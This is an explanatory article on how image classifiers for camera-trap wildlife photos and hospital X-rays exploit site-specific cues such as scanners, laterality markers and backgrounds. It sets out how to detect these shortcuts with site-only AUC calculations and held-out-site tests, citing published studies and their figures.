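# Detecting location-bound shortcuts in camera-trap and hospital imaging models before deployment

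## What a location-bound shortcut is

A camera trap is a camera that biologists fix in one place to record wildlife, triggered by a heat or motion sensor. It may photograph the same clearing thousands of times in a season, and the animals in those pictures are rarely an even mix. Across the 546 camera traps that Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) drew from 17 public datasets for *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, the two most common classes of animal made up about 71% of a trap's images on average. Suppose the most common animal at one clearing is the roe deer. A program that learns to name the species in these pictures can get "deer" right by the shape of the deer, or by the fallen log and birches in the background, because nearly every picture with that log is labeled "deer". Both rules work at the clearing, but only the rule based on the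 deer's shape still works in the next valley, where there is no log.

The rule about the log is a location-bound shortcut, which is a prediction rule that uses features of the site instead of features of the subject. The site is the place or device an image comes from, such as a camera location, a hospital, a department or a single scanner. The subject is the part of the image the label is about, such as the animal or the diseased tissue.

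Hospital images also carry many signs of where they were made. Scanners differ in noise and contrast. Radiographers put a small L or R in the frame (a laterality marker) to show the patient's left or right side, and its shape and position vary between hospitals. Software then crops, sharpens and rescales the picture according to local settings. If one scanner is used mostly for sick patients, the look of its images predicts sickness. In *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables* (2018), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues trained networks on 17,587 hip X-rays and found that a network could identify the scanner model far more reliably than it could detect a fracture.

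### How a shortcut passes the usual test

An image classifier is typically a neural network, which uses millions of adjustable numbers called weights to compute a score for each possible label from an image's pixel values. During training, software compares these scores with labels that people have assigned, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over the whole set of images many times. The procedure does not specify which pixels are relevant, and *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* notes that such algorithms "will use whatever signals are available".

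Developers test the classifier on labelled images set aside before training, usually at random. Of 10,000 pictures from the clearing, 8,000 might go to training and 2,000 to the test. All 2,000 test pictures show the log, so the rule about the log does as well on this test as the rule about deer. Many camera traps also fire in bursts of about one frame per second, so a test picture can show the same deer one second after a training picture.

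Cross-validation, in which developers split the data into several parts and test on each in turn, does not help detect location-bound shortcuts. In *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024) point out that any bias from how a hospital acquires its images is spread equally over all the parts, so the training and test data still share it.

An internal test uses new images from sites that were part of training. A held-out-site test, called external validation in medicine, uses images from sites that played no part in training or in choosing between candidate models. The difference between the two results is the generalization gap. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026) cites a study by Schneider and colleagues, who trained classifiers on 47,279 images from Canadian national parks. The best classifier named the species correctly in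 95.6% of images at its training locations and 68.7% at unseen ones, a gap of 27 percentage points that an internal test alone would have missed. Many medical studies still run only an internal test. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 705 studies that adapted large pretrained models to medical images and could confirm independent external validation in 173 of them.

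Accuracy can also mislead when one label is much more common than the other. Prevalence is the share of a site's images that carry a given label, and about 3% of the hip X-rays in Badgeley and colleagues' data showed a fracture. A program that called every hip intact would have been right about 97% of the time. Medical studies therefore tend to report the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The fracture model's AUC was 0.78, so it scored a random fractured hip above a random intact one 78% of the time.

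Badgeley and colleagues then rebuilt the test set, pairing each fractured hip with an intact one from a patient of similar age, sex, body mass index, pain and history of falls. The AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner, the department and other hospital circumstances, it fell to 0.52, which is no better than guessing. Part of the model's apparent skill had come from patient traits and much of the rest from the circumstances of the scan. However, a hip-fracture model by Gale and colleagues, from a different hospital dataset, kept an AUC of 0.99 after the same kind of matching, although there were fewer variables to match on.

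### The two conditions

A location-bound shortcut can arise only when the site is recognisable in the image and also predicts the label. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) calls these properties detectability and utility. Detectability is how well one can infer an attribute, such as the scanner, from the image, and utility is how well one can infer the label from that attribute alone.

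A location-bound shortcut can greatly improve a model's predictions without anyone noticing. Suppose a hospital has two scanners, each of which makes 1,000 hip X-rays. The emergency department's scanner records 300 fractures and the outpatient clinic's records 20. A model that detects only which scanner was used, and scores every emergency image above every clinic image, gets an AUC of 0.76 (counting ties as half) without using any information about the bones. At a new hospital with one scanner, the same model gets an AUC of 0.5.

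Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) separated the two conditions experimentally in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into tissue and records the ultrasound that comes back. The images came from 295 people, 153 of whom had peripheral artery disease, and were taken with two devices of the same model but different hardware versions. Even after the researchers corrected the images for known device faults, a network could distinguish the devices with an AUC of 1.0, so the site stayed recognisable throughout. They then varied how strongly device and illness were associated in the training data.

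When device and diagnosis were uncorrelated in the training data, the model performed about equally well on both devices, and its results held steady whatever the mix in the test set. With a correlation of −0.5 (where 0 is no link and ±1 a complete one), the model leaned towards "ill" on one device and "healthy" on the other, and its AUC dropped sharply on test data where the link had weakened or reversed. Some bias appeared at a correlation as weak as 0.25. The diagnosis was hard, with an AUC of about 0.77, while the device was very easy to identify. Bender and colleagues think this contrast made the model more likely to rely on the shortcut than it would be with an easier disease or a fainter device signature.

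Researchers can get the same result with more control by planting a shortcut, which means adding an artificial cue to the training images so that they know what the model could learn. *Data AUDIT* (2023) applied heavy JPEG compression more often to malignant cases than to benign ones, then tested models on images with the link reversed, so that every benign case was compressed and no malignant case was. The more closely compression had tracked malignancy in training, the worse the model did, and it soon fell below chance. A model that had merely failed to learn the disease would have scored at chance, so the lower scores show that the model was using compression as a sign of malignancy.

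A network may rely on the site even when the subject predicts the label better. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). In one experiment, they made images with a coloured circle and a coloured square, where the square's colour was the better guide to the label. When the circle was four times the size of the square in area, a standard image network relied too heavily on the circle. The background of a camera-trap picture usually covers far more pixels than the animal, and Hermann and colleagues suggest that this may be why networks rely on backgrounds.

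The two conditions make a shortcut possible but not certain. Phuntsho and colleagues warn that a dataset can contain a misleading correlation that no model uses, and that finding the hospital or scanner in a model's internal features does not show that its predictions depend on that information. Identifying a shortcut also requires someone to decide what the label is supposed to be about, which no statistic can do. The shape of a deer, for example, is also recognisable and predicts "deer", but nobody calls it a shortcut.

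### Three causes of failure at a new site

A classifier that does badly at a new site may have relied on a shortcut that doesn't work there, or it may have learned the right thing and run into one of two other problems.

The subject may look different at a new site. A camera with a white flash shows a bobcat in colour, while an infrared camera shows it in grey. Another camera may sit so close to the path that only a flank fits in the frame. In a hospital, a new imaging protocol or a different patient population can change how the same lung disease appears. In these cases the model uses the animal or the tissue, as intended, but its training images did not include enough of the ways that subject can look.

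Accuracy may also fall at a new site because the mix of labels is different. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 95% of deer and 60% of foxes at every site. At a site with 90% deer and 10% foxes, it is right in 91.5% of images. At a site with 30% deer and 70% foxes, it is right in 70.5%. Accuracy is 21 points lower at the second site even though the model identifies each species equally well at both.

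Changing the proportion of positive cases in a test set affects some common measures but not AUC. When Badgeley and colleagues randomly discarded images of intact hips until half of the test images showed a fracture, the AUC barely changed (0.78 to 0.77). The area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on the proportion of the model's fracture predictions that are correct, rose from 0.11 to 0.74.

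The cause matters because the repairs differ. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) call a change in the label mix "prevalence shift" and a change in the images themselves "covariate shift". Developers can often correct a prevalence shift by recalibrating the model's output scores, but the same correction can do serious harm if the images have changed. The two shifts are easy to confuse because a new scanner can change a model's scores in much the same way as a rise in disease.

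This division is useful but does not isolate shortcuts. A new scanner is a covariate shift whether it changes how the tumour looks or removes the cue the model had been using instead of the tumour. In practice the changes also occur together, since a new hospital has its own machines, patients and disease rates. A lost shortcut, an unfamiliar-looking subject and a new mix of labels can each lower performance, so a test for location-bound shortcuts has to distinguish between them, which it cannot do from the drop in performance alone.

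### Four types of shortcut

Shortcuts also differ in where they sit in the image and in how far they travel, and this decides which tests can catch them.

Some cues are visible and confined to a small part of the image. The laterality marker on an X-ray is one, and so are the pen marks that surgeons draw around a suspicious mole, which *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists among the known medical shortcuts. The printed strip with the camera's name would be a similar cue in a camera-trap picture. Developers can crop out or paint over such cues if someone has thought to look for them.

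Diffuse cues, such as contrast, sharpness, noise and compression, are spread across the whole image, often too faintly for people to see. Ong Ly and colleagues give the example of contrast, which depends on the machine's settings. Those settings differ between wards, and the wards have different shares of sick patients. Cropping does little to remove such cues. Bender and colleagues could still identify the device with an AUC of 0.98 from patches of skin and muscle 3 millimetres square, about 1% of the original image, when they used all the light wavelengths.

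The typical shortcut in wildlife pictures is scene content, meaning whatever surrounds the animal at a given place, such as trees, rocks or a water hole. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) notes that models learn to associate species with the backgrounds, vegetation and lighting of particular camera stations. This scenery is visible to anyone and fills most of the frame. It also helps predict the species, because each location has its own mix of animals, as Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) show in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. Current camera-trap software reduces the problem by running a detector first and passing only a crop around the animal to the species classifier. Some scenery still remains in the crop. Jeon and colleagues, for example, enlarged each crop by 50% to keep some of the background context.

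The remaining type of shortcut relies on a cue that also holds at new sites, so it is not strictly location-bound. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a tube called a chest drain, and many X-rays in public collections were taken after that treatment. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) describes how a network can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. Because hospitals everywhere use drains, a model that relies on them can score well in external validation, but it fails on patients who have not been treated yet, who are the ones who need the diagnosis. The ruler that dermatologists place beside a worrying mole is the same kind of cue. The portable X-ray machine used for patients too ill to leave their beds may be another, and one pneumonia model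 learned to associate it with the disease.

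## How a model turns the hospital of origin into a diagnosis

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) is the clearest demonstration of a location-bound shortcut in medicine. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai in New York and 3,807 from the Indiana University network. Pneumonia prevalence was 1.2% at NIH, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.0% at Indiana.

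The researchers trained the same type of network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images, and on both together. They used no Indiana images to train the pneumonia models, so Indiana served as the held-out site.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on NIH and Mount Sinai mixed | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
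| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The pooled model's AUC (bottom row) falls from 0.931 on the internal test to 0.815 at Indiana. At each training hospital, the pooled model does little or no better than a model trained there alone (0.805 against 0.802 at Mount Sinai, 0.733 against 0.750 at NIH). It reaches 0.931 only when the test mixes images from both hospitals, because it can then raise its AUC by ranking Mount Sinai's patients above NIH's.

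The difference would be large for a screening programme. Zech and colleagues set a separate cut-off for each test set so that the model caught about 95% of the pneumonia cases in it. The pooled model then wrongly flagged 29% of the images without pneumonia in the mixed test set, compared with 55% in Mount Sinai's images alone and 77% in both NIH's and Indiana's. The 29% results from mixing images from different hospitals, and doctors at each of the three hospitals would have seen a much higher rate.

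The pooled model's 0.815 at Indiana is the highest figure in that column, perhaps because it had more images to learn from, although the confidence intervals of all three models overlap there. The harm in this comparison was that the internal test greatly overstated how well the model would do elsewhere.

### The AUC of the hospital alone

Zech and colleagues also tested a rule that ignores the X-ray and ranks each patient by the pneumonia prevalence at their hospital. They added this test after outside reviewers had read the analysis. On the mixed test set, the rule had an AUC of 0.861, which is most of the way from chance (0.5) to the network's 0.931.

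That number follows from simple counting. Let *a* be the share of pneumonia cases that come from Mount Sinai, the high-prevalence hospital, and *b* the share of images without pneumonia that come from NIH. Suppose we draw one case and one non-case at random.

- With probability *ab*, the case is from Mount Sinai and the non-case from NIH, and the rule ranks them correctly.
- With probability *a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*b*, both are from the same hospital. The rule gives them equal scores, and a tie counts as half.
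- With probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), the case is from NIH and the non-case from Mount Sinai, and the rule gets the order wrong.

Adding these up gives

AUC = *ab* + ½[*a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*b*] = (*a* + *b*)/2.

Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, proves the general result that the AUC of any two-valued score is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, and warns that the treatment of ties matters a great deal for such scores. Most statistical software counts each tie as half, but if ties counted for nothing, the AUC would be *ab*.

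The Mount Sinai test set had 8,388 images, which at a prevalence of 34.2% gives about 2,869 cases and 5,519 non-cases. The NIH test set had 22,062 images, which at 1.2% gives about 265 cases and 21,797 non-cases. So *a* is 2,869/3,134, or 0.915, *b* is 21,797/27,316, or 0.798, and their average is 0.857. This differs slightly from 0.861 because the prevalences are for the whole collection, not the test sets. The accuracy, sensitivity and specificity that Zech and colleagues report imply that about 36% of Mount Sinai's test images were positive, and with that figure the formula gives 0.86.

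The same counting can closely reproduce the network's score. Suppose the network ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, and within each hospital ranked patients only as well as the table shows. It would correctly rank all the pairs with a Mount Sinai case and an NIH non-case, which make up 73% of the total. It would also correctly rank 80.5% of the pairs within Mount Sinai and 73.3% of those within NIH. Its score would be 0.929, close to the reported 0.931.

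This match does not prove that the network identified the hospital and based its scores on it. The model trained only on Mount Sinai images, with no NIH images for comparison, still reached 0.862 on the mixed test set, so something else also separated the two groups. Mount Sinai's patients may have had more visible disease.

### Where the 34.2% came from

Zech and colleagues write that Mount Sinai's prevalence was very high likely because most of its images were portable scans of very ill inpatients, whereas all of Indiana's patients were outpatients.

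The other reason is that each source's images were labelled differently. Curators at Indiana read the radiology reports and assigned labels by hand. NIH's labels came from a text-mining system with handwritten rules. For Mount Sinai, the researchers trained their own text classifier on 405 hand-labelled reports, and they counted an image as positive even if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. The preprint *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018) reports that this classifier found 34 of 41 pneumonia reports in a test sample and wrongly marked 7 of the other 81 as positive.

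The shortcut works whether Mount Sinai's extra positives come from sicker patients or more generous labels, because a network that recognises the hospital and raises its score gets more labels right in both cases. But the labelling does complicate the external result, since a model that learned Mount Sinai's loose definition of pneumonia will lose some AUC against Indiana's labels even if it uses only the lungs.

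### Changing the prevalence on purpose

To separate the shortcut from these other differences, Zech and colleagues varied the gap in pneumonia prevalence between the two hospital systems. They drew five cohorts of 20,000 patients, with 10,000 from each system, and kept the overall prevalence at 5%. Men and women had equal rates of pneumonia in every cohort. The scanners and labelling methods did not change between cohorts, so the hospitals were equally recognisable in each one, and all that changed was how much recognising them helped to predict pneumonia.

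This works like a dose-response test in medicine, where an effect that grows with the dose is better evidence of a cause than a single comparison. The dose here is the hospital-only AUC. In the most extreme Mount Sinai cohort, 9.9% of Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of NIH patients had pneumonia, or 990 and 10 cases. Of the 1,000 patients with pneumonia, 990 came from Mount Sinai, so *a* is 0.99. Of the 19,000 without pneumonia, 9,990 came from NIH, so *b* is 0.526. The hospital-only AUC is therefore 0.76. The same calculation applies to the other cohorts.

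| Prevalence at Mount Sinai / NIH | Hospital-only AUC (calculated) | Network, internal AUC | Network, AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With equal prevalence, the internal and external results are almost the same. As the imbalance grows in either direction, the internal AUC rises and the AUC at Indiana falls. The generalization gap is 0.258 in the top row, compared with 0.007 in the balanced cohort. Someone choosing among the five models by internal test results would have picked the one in the top row.

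The effect is weaker when NIH is the hospital with more pneumonia. One probable reason is that most cases in those cohorts are NIH images, which the networks ranked less accurately even within that hospital (0.750 against 0.802 for the models trained at one site).

This experiment gives much stronger evidence that prevalence differences inflate the internal score than that they damage performance elsewhere. The rise in internal AUC is well beyond chance, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.707–0.772 for the balanced Mount Sinai cohort and 0.885–0.914 for the most extreme one. The fall at Indiana is much less certain because only 39 of Indiana's images showed pneumonia, and the corresponding intervals, 0.645–0.819 and 0.552–0.730, overlap. A real loss is still likely, since all four imbalanced models did worse at Indiana than the balanced one, and in each direction of imbalance the more extreme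 cohort did worst.

### What made the hospitals recognisable

The researchers trained a separate network to identify which hospital system an image came from. It was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 test images from NIH (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (99.98%) and 737 of 771 from Indiana (95.6%).

The laterality markers, metal tokens in the corner of the frame, had an especially strong influence on the network's decisions. The blog post *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* describes an X-ray that ranked near the top of the NIH images for predicted pneumonia risk, mainly because of the lower edges of the frame. The suspicious area in the right lung counted against the diagnosis.

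The model could still have identified the hospital if the markers had been removed. Zech and colleagues divided 100 NIH images into a grid of 49 regions and calculated how strongly each region pointed to NIH. On average, 35.7 of the 49 regions were each enough on their own to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty, and every image had at least 21 such regions. The regions are not fully independent, because this type of network computes each one from a wider patch of the image.

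Later experiments that cropped the images directly support this. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used four public X-ray collections: NIH's, MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford and PadChest from Spain. They gave a network only the central 8 × 8 pixels of each image, about 0.1% of its area. It could still tell MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert images from NIH and PadChest ones with 99.6% accuracy, and it identified the exact collection 73% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

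In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack and Dai (2025) tried to remove the clues from the same four collections. They converted all images to one size, file format and compression level, cropped them to the lungs, and blacked out the top two corners, where markers usually appear. A network still identified which collection an image came from with 99.3% accuracy. Its accuracy was 99.0% when everything except the lungs, heart and main blood vessels was blacked out.

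Image processing is part of the explanation. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the publishers of these collections shrink the images and normalise their contrast in different ways, which leaves characteristic patterns of brightness. But when Dack and Dai reduced each image to thin white outlines of the organs, which carry no brightness information, the network was still right 88.6% of the time. Probably the patients' build or posture also differs between collections, or the software that drew the outlines behaves differently on each.

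### Departments within one hospital

Both conditions for a shortcut can hold even when a model is trained and used at a single hospital. Zech and colleagues checked this with Mount Sinai's portable X-rays, which came from inpatient wards and the emergency department. A network identified the source correctly for all 6,254 test images, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

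The cause was that the wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm ones. The hospital's archive stored the Fujifilm images with inverted colours, so air appeared white, and those images also carried distinctive printed text. The researchers discovered this only afterwards, when they looked through the images by hand.

In this case, however, a model that recognized the department perfectly would have gained almost nothing on a test of the whole group. About 94% of the pneumonia cases came from the wards, but so did about 92% of the patients without pneumonia, and the formula gives a department-only AUC of just 0.51. The model might still have scored emergency patients slightly too low.

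Hospital circumstances can matter far more than this. Badgeley and colleagues studied hip X-rays that also came from the Mount Sinai system. A model given only facts such as the scanner, the department and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the model given the X-ray. Adding image features to the hospital facts did not improve on the 0.89.

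### Pooling other hospitals and diseases

Zech and colleagues used one pair of training hospitals and one disease. Compton and colleagues repeated the pooling across their four collections and nine labels, which made 108 combinations of a starting hospital, an added hospital and a label. They judged each model by its worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest of four accuracies measured separately for the sick and healthy patients at each of the two hospitals.

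Adding the second hospital lowered this figure in 47 of the 108 combinations (43%), even though the test included images from that hospital. Pooling tended to do more harm when the added hospital had a much lower prevalence than the original. This could happen without a shortcut, because extra healthy images can lower all of a model's scores and push more sick patients below a fixed cut-off. But in 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose for patients whom a hospital-only rule would label correctly and fell for those it would mislabel, as we would expect if the model relied on the hospital. Ong Ly and colleagues, who also pooled X-ray collections, likewise suggest that a network may first identify the source and then apply the shortcuts that work there.

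The effect of pooling also depended on the disease. Pooling nearly always helped with an enlarged heart, which is fairly easy to see, and often hurt with pneumonia, which is harder to see. Compton and colleagues offer the same explanation as Bender and colleagues, that a network relies more on the site when the diagnosis is hard.

One fix is to discard healthy images from the hospital with less disease until the prevalences match, as in Zech and colleagues' balanced cohort. This improved on plain pooling in 45 of the 47 cases where pooling had been harmful, but the balanced model also beat the model trained on a single hospital in only 33. Balancing made the result worse in 26 of the 61 cases where pooling had helped, probably because it discarded useful images.

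### Calculating the site-only score before training

The hospital-only AUC requires only a list of labels and sites, so a developer can calculate it before training anything. The developer scores each test image with its site's prevalence in the training data, then computes the AUC, counting ties as half. For two sites the result is (*a* + *b*)/2, and the same method works for any number of sites.

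A result near 0.5 means that knowing the site would barely help on this test set. If the result is high, the pooled AUC cannot be used to measure how well the model reads images. In the pneumonia study, the model's pooled AUC was 0.931, only 0.07 above the 0.861 obtained from the site alone. With a result this high, the developer should report the AUC within each site, where knowing the site gives no advantage, and consider balancing the training data.

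The score reaches its maximum of 1 when all the positives come from one source and all the negatives from another. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes this arrangement in early COVID-19 models as near worst-case confounding. Cancer models can have a similar problem at individual centres. In *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning*, when the training images from a centre showed only one type of lung cancer, networks learned to link that centre's image artefacts to that type.

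The calculation is limited by what the records include. It should cover scanners, departments, portable machines and dates as well as hospitals. A table that listed only hospitals would have missed Mount Sinai's inverted images. Dates matter because, as Bender and colleagues point out, one device can change through wear or a software update. If a study enrols its sick patients before such a change and its healthy ones after, the state of the device predicts the diagnosis.

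## Testing at camera locations left out of training

Developers can calculate a site-only score before training, but it measures only how much a model could gain from a location shortcut. To see how a finished model performs without the shortcut, they run a held-out-site test, which needs labelled pictures from locations used in training and from locations left out of it. Camera-trap surveys suit this test well because they often use dozens or hundreds of cameras and record which one took each picture.

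### Building the test

The developers randomly choose a set of camera locations, often a fifth of the total, and move every picture from those locations into the test set. They also need a second test set from the training locations for comparison.

The second set is easy to build incorrectly when cameras take bursts of near-identical frames. Schneider, Greenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Three critical factors affecting automated image species recognition performance for camera traps*, reported the accuracies mentioned earlier, 95.6% at known locations and 68.7% at new ones. Their cameras took five frames per trigger, one second apart, and they used a random tenth of all the frames as test images for known locations. The chance that none of a test image's four companion frames ended up in training was therefore about 1 in 10,000 (0.1⁴). Recognising near-copies accounts for part of the 95.6%,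 so the 27-point gap probably overstates how much accuracy falls at a new location.

Beery and colleagues avoided this by training on pictures from even days and testing on pictures from odd days. They alternated days because plants and animals change with the seasons, so a single cut-off date would have added a second difference between the training and test pictures.

File names sometimes no longer show which frames came from the same burst. Fergus could identify the burst from the file name for only 38% of the 48,364 images in a British archive. Fergus therefore also compared every pair of images by content, linked near-identical ones, and assigned each linked group whole to training, validation or test. About 16–18% of the validation and test images still had the same camera view as a training image, so this was an internal test.

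Test images from an outside source also need to be checked for overlap with the training data. Fergus's outside images came from MammalWeb, a British citizen-science project, and 1,039 of the 21,640 were exact copies of images in the archive. Fergus removed every burst that contained a copy, which left 20,212 images. But 25 of the 51 contributors had supplied copied images, and their remaining pictures might still come from training cameras, so Fergus also scored the 1,850 images from the other 26 contributors separately. The British model got 90.5% right on these and 88.8% on the larger set, so there was no sign that shared cameras had inflated the result.

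Developers also need new locations for choosing between models, separate from the ones in the final test. If they pick the best of many trained models by its score at the test locations, that score is partly luck. Beery and colleagues set aside one location for choosing between models, and their results barely changed when they tried two others in its place.

In *Copy-paste augmentation improves automatic species identification in camera trap images*, Mesnage, Corbett and colleagues cut animals out of training pictures, pasted them onto empty scenes from the test locations and added the results to the training data. Over ten random splits by location, this improved their score at the test locations by 8 ± 2%. The images they used to monitor training also came from the test locations. The result is useful for someone who already has empty pictures from a new camera, but it does not measure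 performance at a camera the developers have no pictures from.

Developers should report a result for each location as well as the total, because a model can fail at one location without this being clear from either its overall accuracy or its average across locations. Suppose a classifier is right in 85% of images at each of eight quiet cameras with 1,000 images each, and in 45% at one busy camera with 12,000. Its accuracy over all images is 61%, and its average over the nine cameras is 81%.

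### The first benchmark

None of the earlier camera-trap studies that Beery and colleagues reviewed had reported results at unseen locations. Their dataset has 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest and covers 15 animal classes. They chose locations from one region so that the same species would appear throughout and mainly the surroundings would differ. They took the training images from ten locations, used one location to choose models, and tested on the other nine.

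The classifier named the wrong animal in 19.06% of images at known locations and 41.04% at new ones. The overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so it probably does not explain the gap. Difficulty in finding the animal doesn't seem to explain it either, because the performance of a separate program that only had to draw a box around each animal dropped much less at new locations, and hardly at all when it could use all the frames in a burst.

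More pictures from the same cameras helped little. In a version of the experiment with cropped images, training on a quarter of the images gave 80.6% accuracy at new locations, half gave 83.0% and all gave 83.4%. Beery and colleagues fitted lines to the per-species results and estimated that a model needed 10,000 training examples of a species to reach the error rate at new locations that it reached with 500 at known ones. The fit was loose, so the 20-fold difference is approximate.

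### What cropping to the animal changes

If the classifier was using the scenery, cropping each picture to the animal should help at new locations. Beery and colleagues cropped the pictures using hand-drawn boxes. The error rate fell to 19.56% at new locations and 8.14% at known ones, so it was still more than twice as high at new locations.

Cropping removes most of the background, but it also enlarges the animal. The network took inputs of 299 × 299 pixels, so an animal a tenth as wide as the frame was about 30 pixels across in a whole image and almost 299 in a crop. That extra detail helps at any camera. Cropping reduced the error by 57% at known locations and 52% at new ones. If it had only removed background, the error at known locations should have risen, because the classifier would have lost a useful cue.

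The gap shrank from 22 percentage points to 11, but this does not show that the background caused half of it. If cropping only added detail, and that detail removed about half of all mistakes wherever they occurred, the gap would also halve and the ratio between the two error rates would stay about the same, which is close to what happened.

The remaining gap is more informative because scenery outside the box cannot have caused it. Scenery inside the box, around the animal's legs and back, may explain part of it, but part must come from the animals themselves, which look different from a new angle or distance, or under a different flash. In one example, the classifier mistook a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose for a raccoon.

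Cropping looks more successful in *Can CNN-based species classification generalise across variation in habitat* (Norman, Bischoff and colleagues, 2022), which used images from 640 camera deployments in Borneo. The sites ranged from undisturbed forest to open ground, and the researchers sorted them into five levels of disturbance. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's "civet" labels that are right) with recall (the share of real civets it finds). They averaged the score over all species, so that rare ones counted as much as common ones. A perfect score is 1.

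A classifier trained on images from four disturbance levels scored 0.41 with whole images and 0.73 with crops when both the cameras and the disturbance levels were new. Subtracting Norman and colleagues' scores from 1 makes the two studies easier to compare, because both then measure failure.

| Study area and input | Known locations | New locations | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Southwest, whole images (error) | 19% | 41% | 22 points | 2.2 |
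| American Southwest, crops (error) | 8% | 20% | 11 points | 2.4 |
| Borneo, whole images (shortfall in F1) | 26% | 56% | 30 points | 2.2 |
| Borneo, crops (shortfall in F1) | 13% | 23% | 10 points | 1.8 |

The Borneo rows compare new cameras with known ones at disturbance levels included in training (four levels for whole images, five for crops). On this scale, the two studies disagree much less than they appear to. In both, cropping lowered failure at new and known locations, and a substantial gap between them remained. But the ratio fell in Borneo and rose slightly in the Southwest.

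The number of training cameras is a likely reason. Beery and colleagues trained on ten locations, so their classifier had seen each species from only a few angles and distances, and cropping cannot add others. The Borneo survey had far more cameras. The scenery may also have done more harm in Borneo before cropping, since dense forest fills much of each frame and can hide an animal. A further difference is that Norman and colleagues used boxes from MegaDetector, a program that finds animals without naming them, and left out the pictures in which it found nothing. Most of those pictures did contain an animal, often just a leg or tail at the edge of the frame.

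In practice, nobody can leave out the pictures in which the detector missed the animal. When Norman and colleagues put them back, accuracy fell by 5% for the classifier trained on crops but by only 1% for the one trained on whole images, which could still identify the animal. Detectors also find animals in empty pictures. In Fergus's British test, MegaDetector did so in 848 of 2,857 empty pictures, and the species classifier, which had no label for "empty", assigned a species to every one of the 848.

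The background can still matter after cropping, because a crop can include some of it. Fergus's crops, for example, extend past each side of the box by 20% of its longer side, so about half of the crop around a square box is background or other surroundings. When Norman and colleagues trained on crops from one disturbance level, the score at new cameras in the other levels averaged 0.62, compared with 0.73 when they trained on four levels with the same total number of images. They attribute the gap to differences in background, although the light on the animal also changes between forest and open ground.

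### Larger tests

Nine test locations are few, and later benchmarks use more. *The iWildCam 2018 Challenge Dataset*, by Beery, Mac Aodha and colleagues, describes a public competition with 143 locations: 70 for training, 5 new ones for choosing models and 68 for the test. Competitors only had to decide whether a picture contained an animal. The organisers' model was right 74.1% of the time and the winner's 93.4%. The winner also tried a method meant to remove location information from the model, but it brought no overall improvement.

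*WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for models that face changed conditions, includes a later iWildCam dataset with 182 species labels. The dataset has 129,809 training images from 243 cameras, a test set of 8,154 other images from the same cameras, and a second test set of 42,791 images from 48 new cameras (*Accuracy on the Line*, 2021). Another 32 cameras provide images for choosing models (*Improving Baselines in the Wild*, 2021). The main measure is F1 averaged over species.

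Google's SpeciesNet was trained on more than 65 million images and has over 2,000 labels. It runs MegaDetector first and then classifies the crop. *To crop or not to crop* (Ahumada, Beery and colleagues, 2024) compared this with classifying whole images, and Fergus puts the gain from cropping at around 25% in average F1. Ahumada and colleagues note that camera-trap tools in general perform poorly on small animals and lose accuracy outside the ecosystems in their training data.

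Two recent studies compare SpeciesNet with smaller regional models. In the British study, from October 2026, Fergus adapted DeepFaune, a classifier for European wildlife, to identify 28 kinds of British animal. Some of the original DeepFaune's labels are broader, such as a single label for all squirrels, so Fergus also scored every model using the broader labels. The original DeepFaune correctly classified 91.4% of the 20,212 outside images, the British version 88.8% and SpeciesNet 73.4%.

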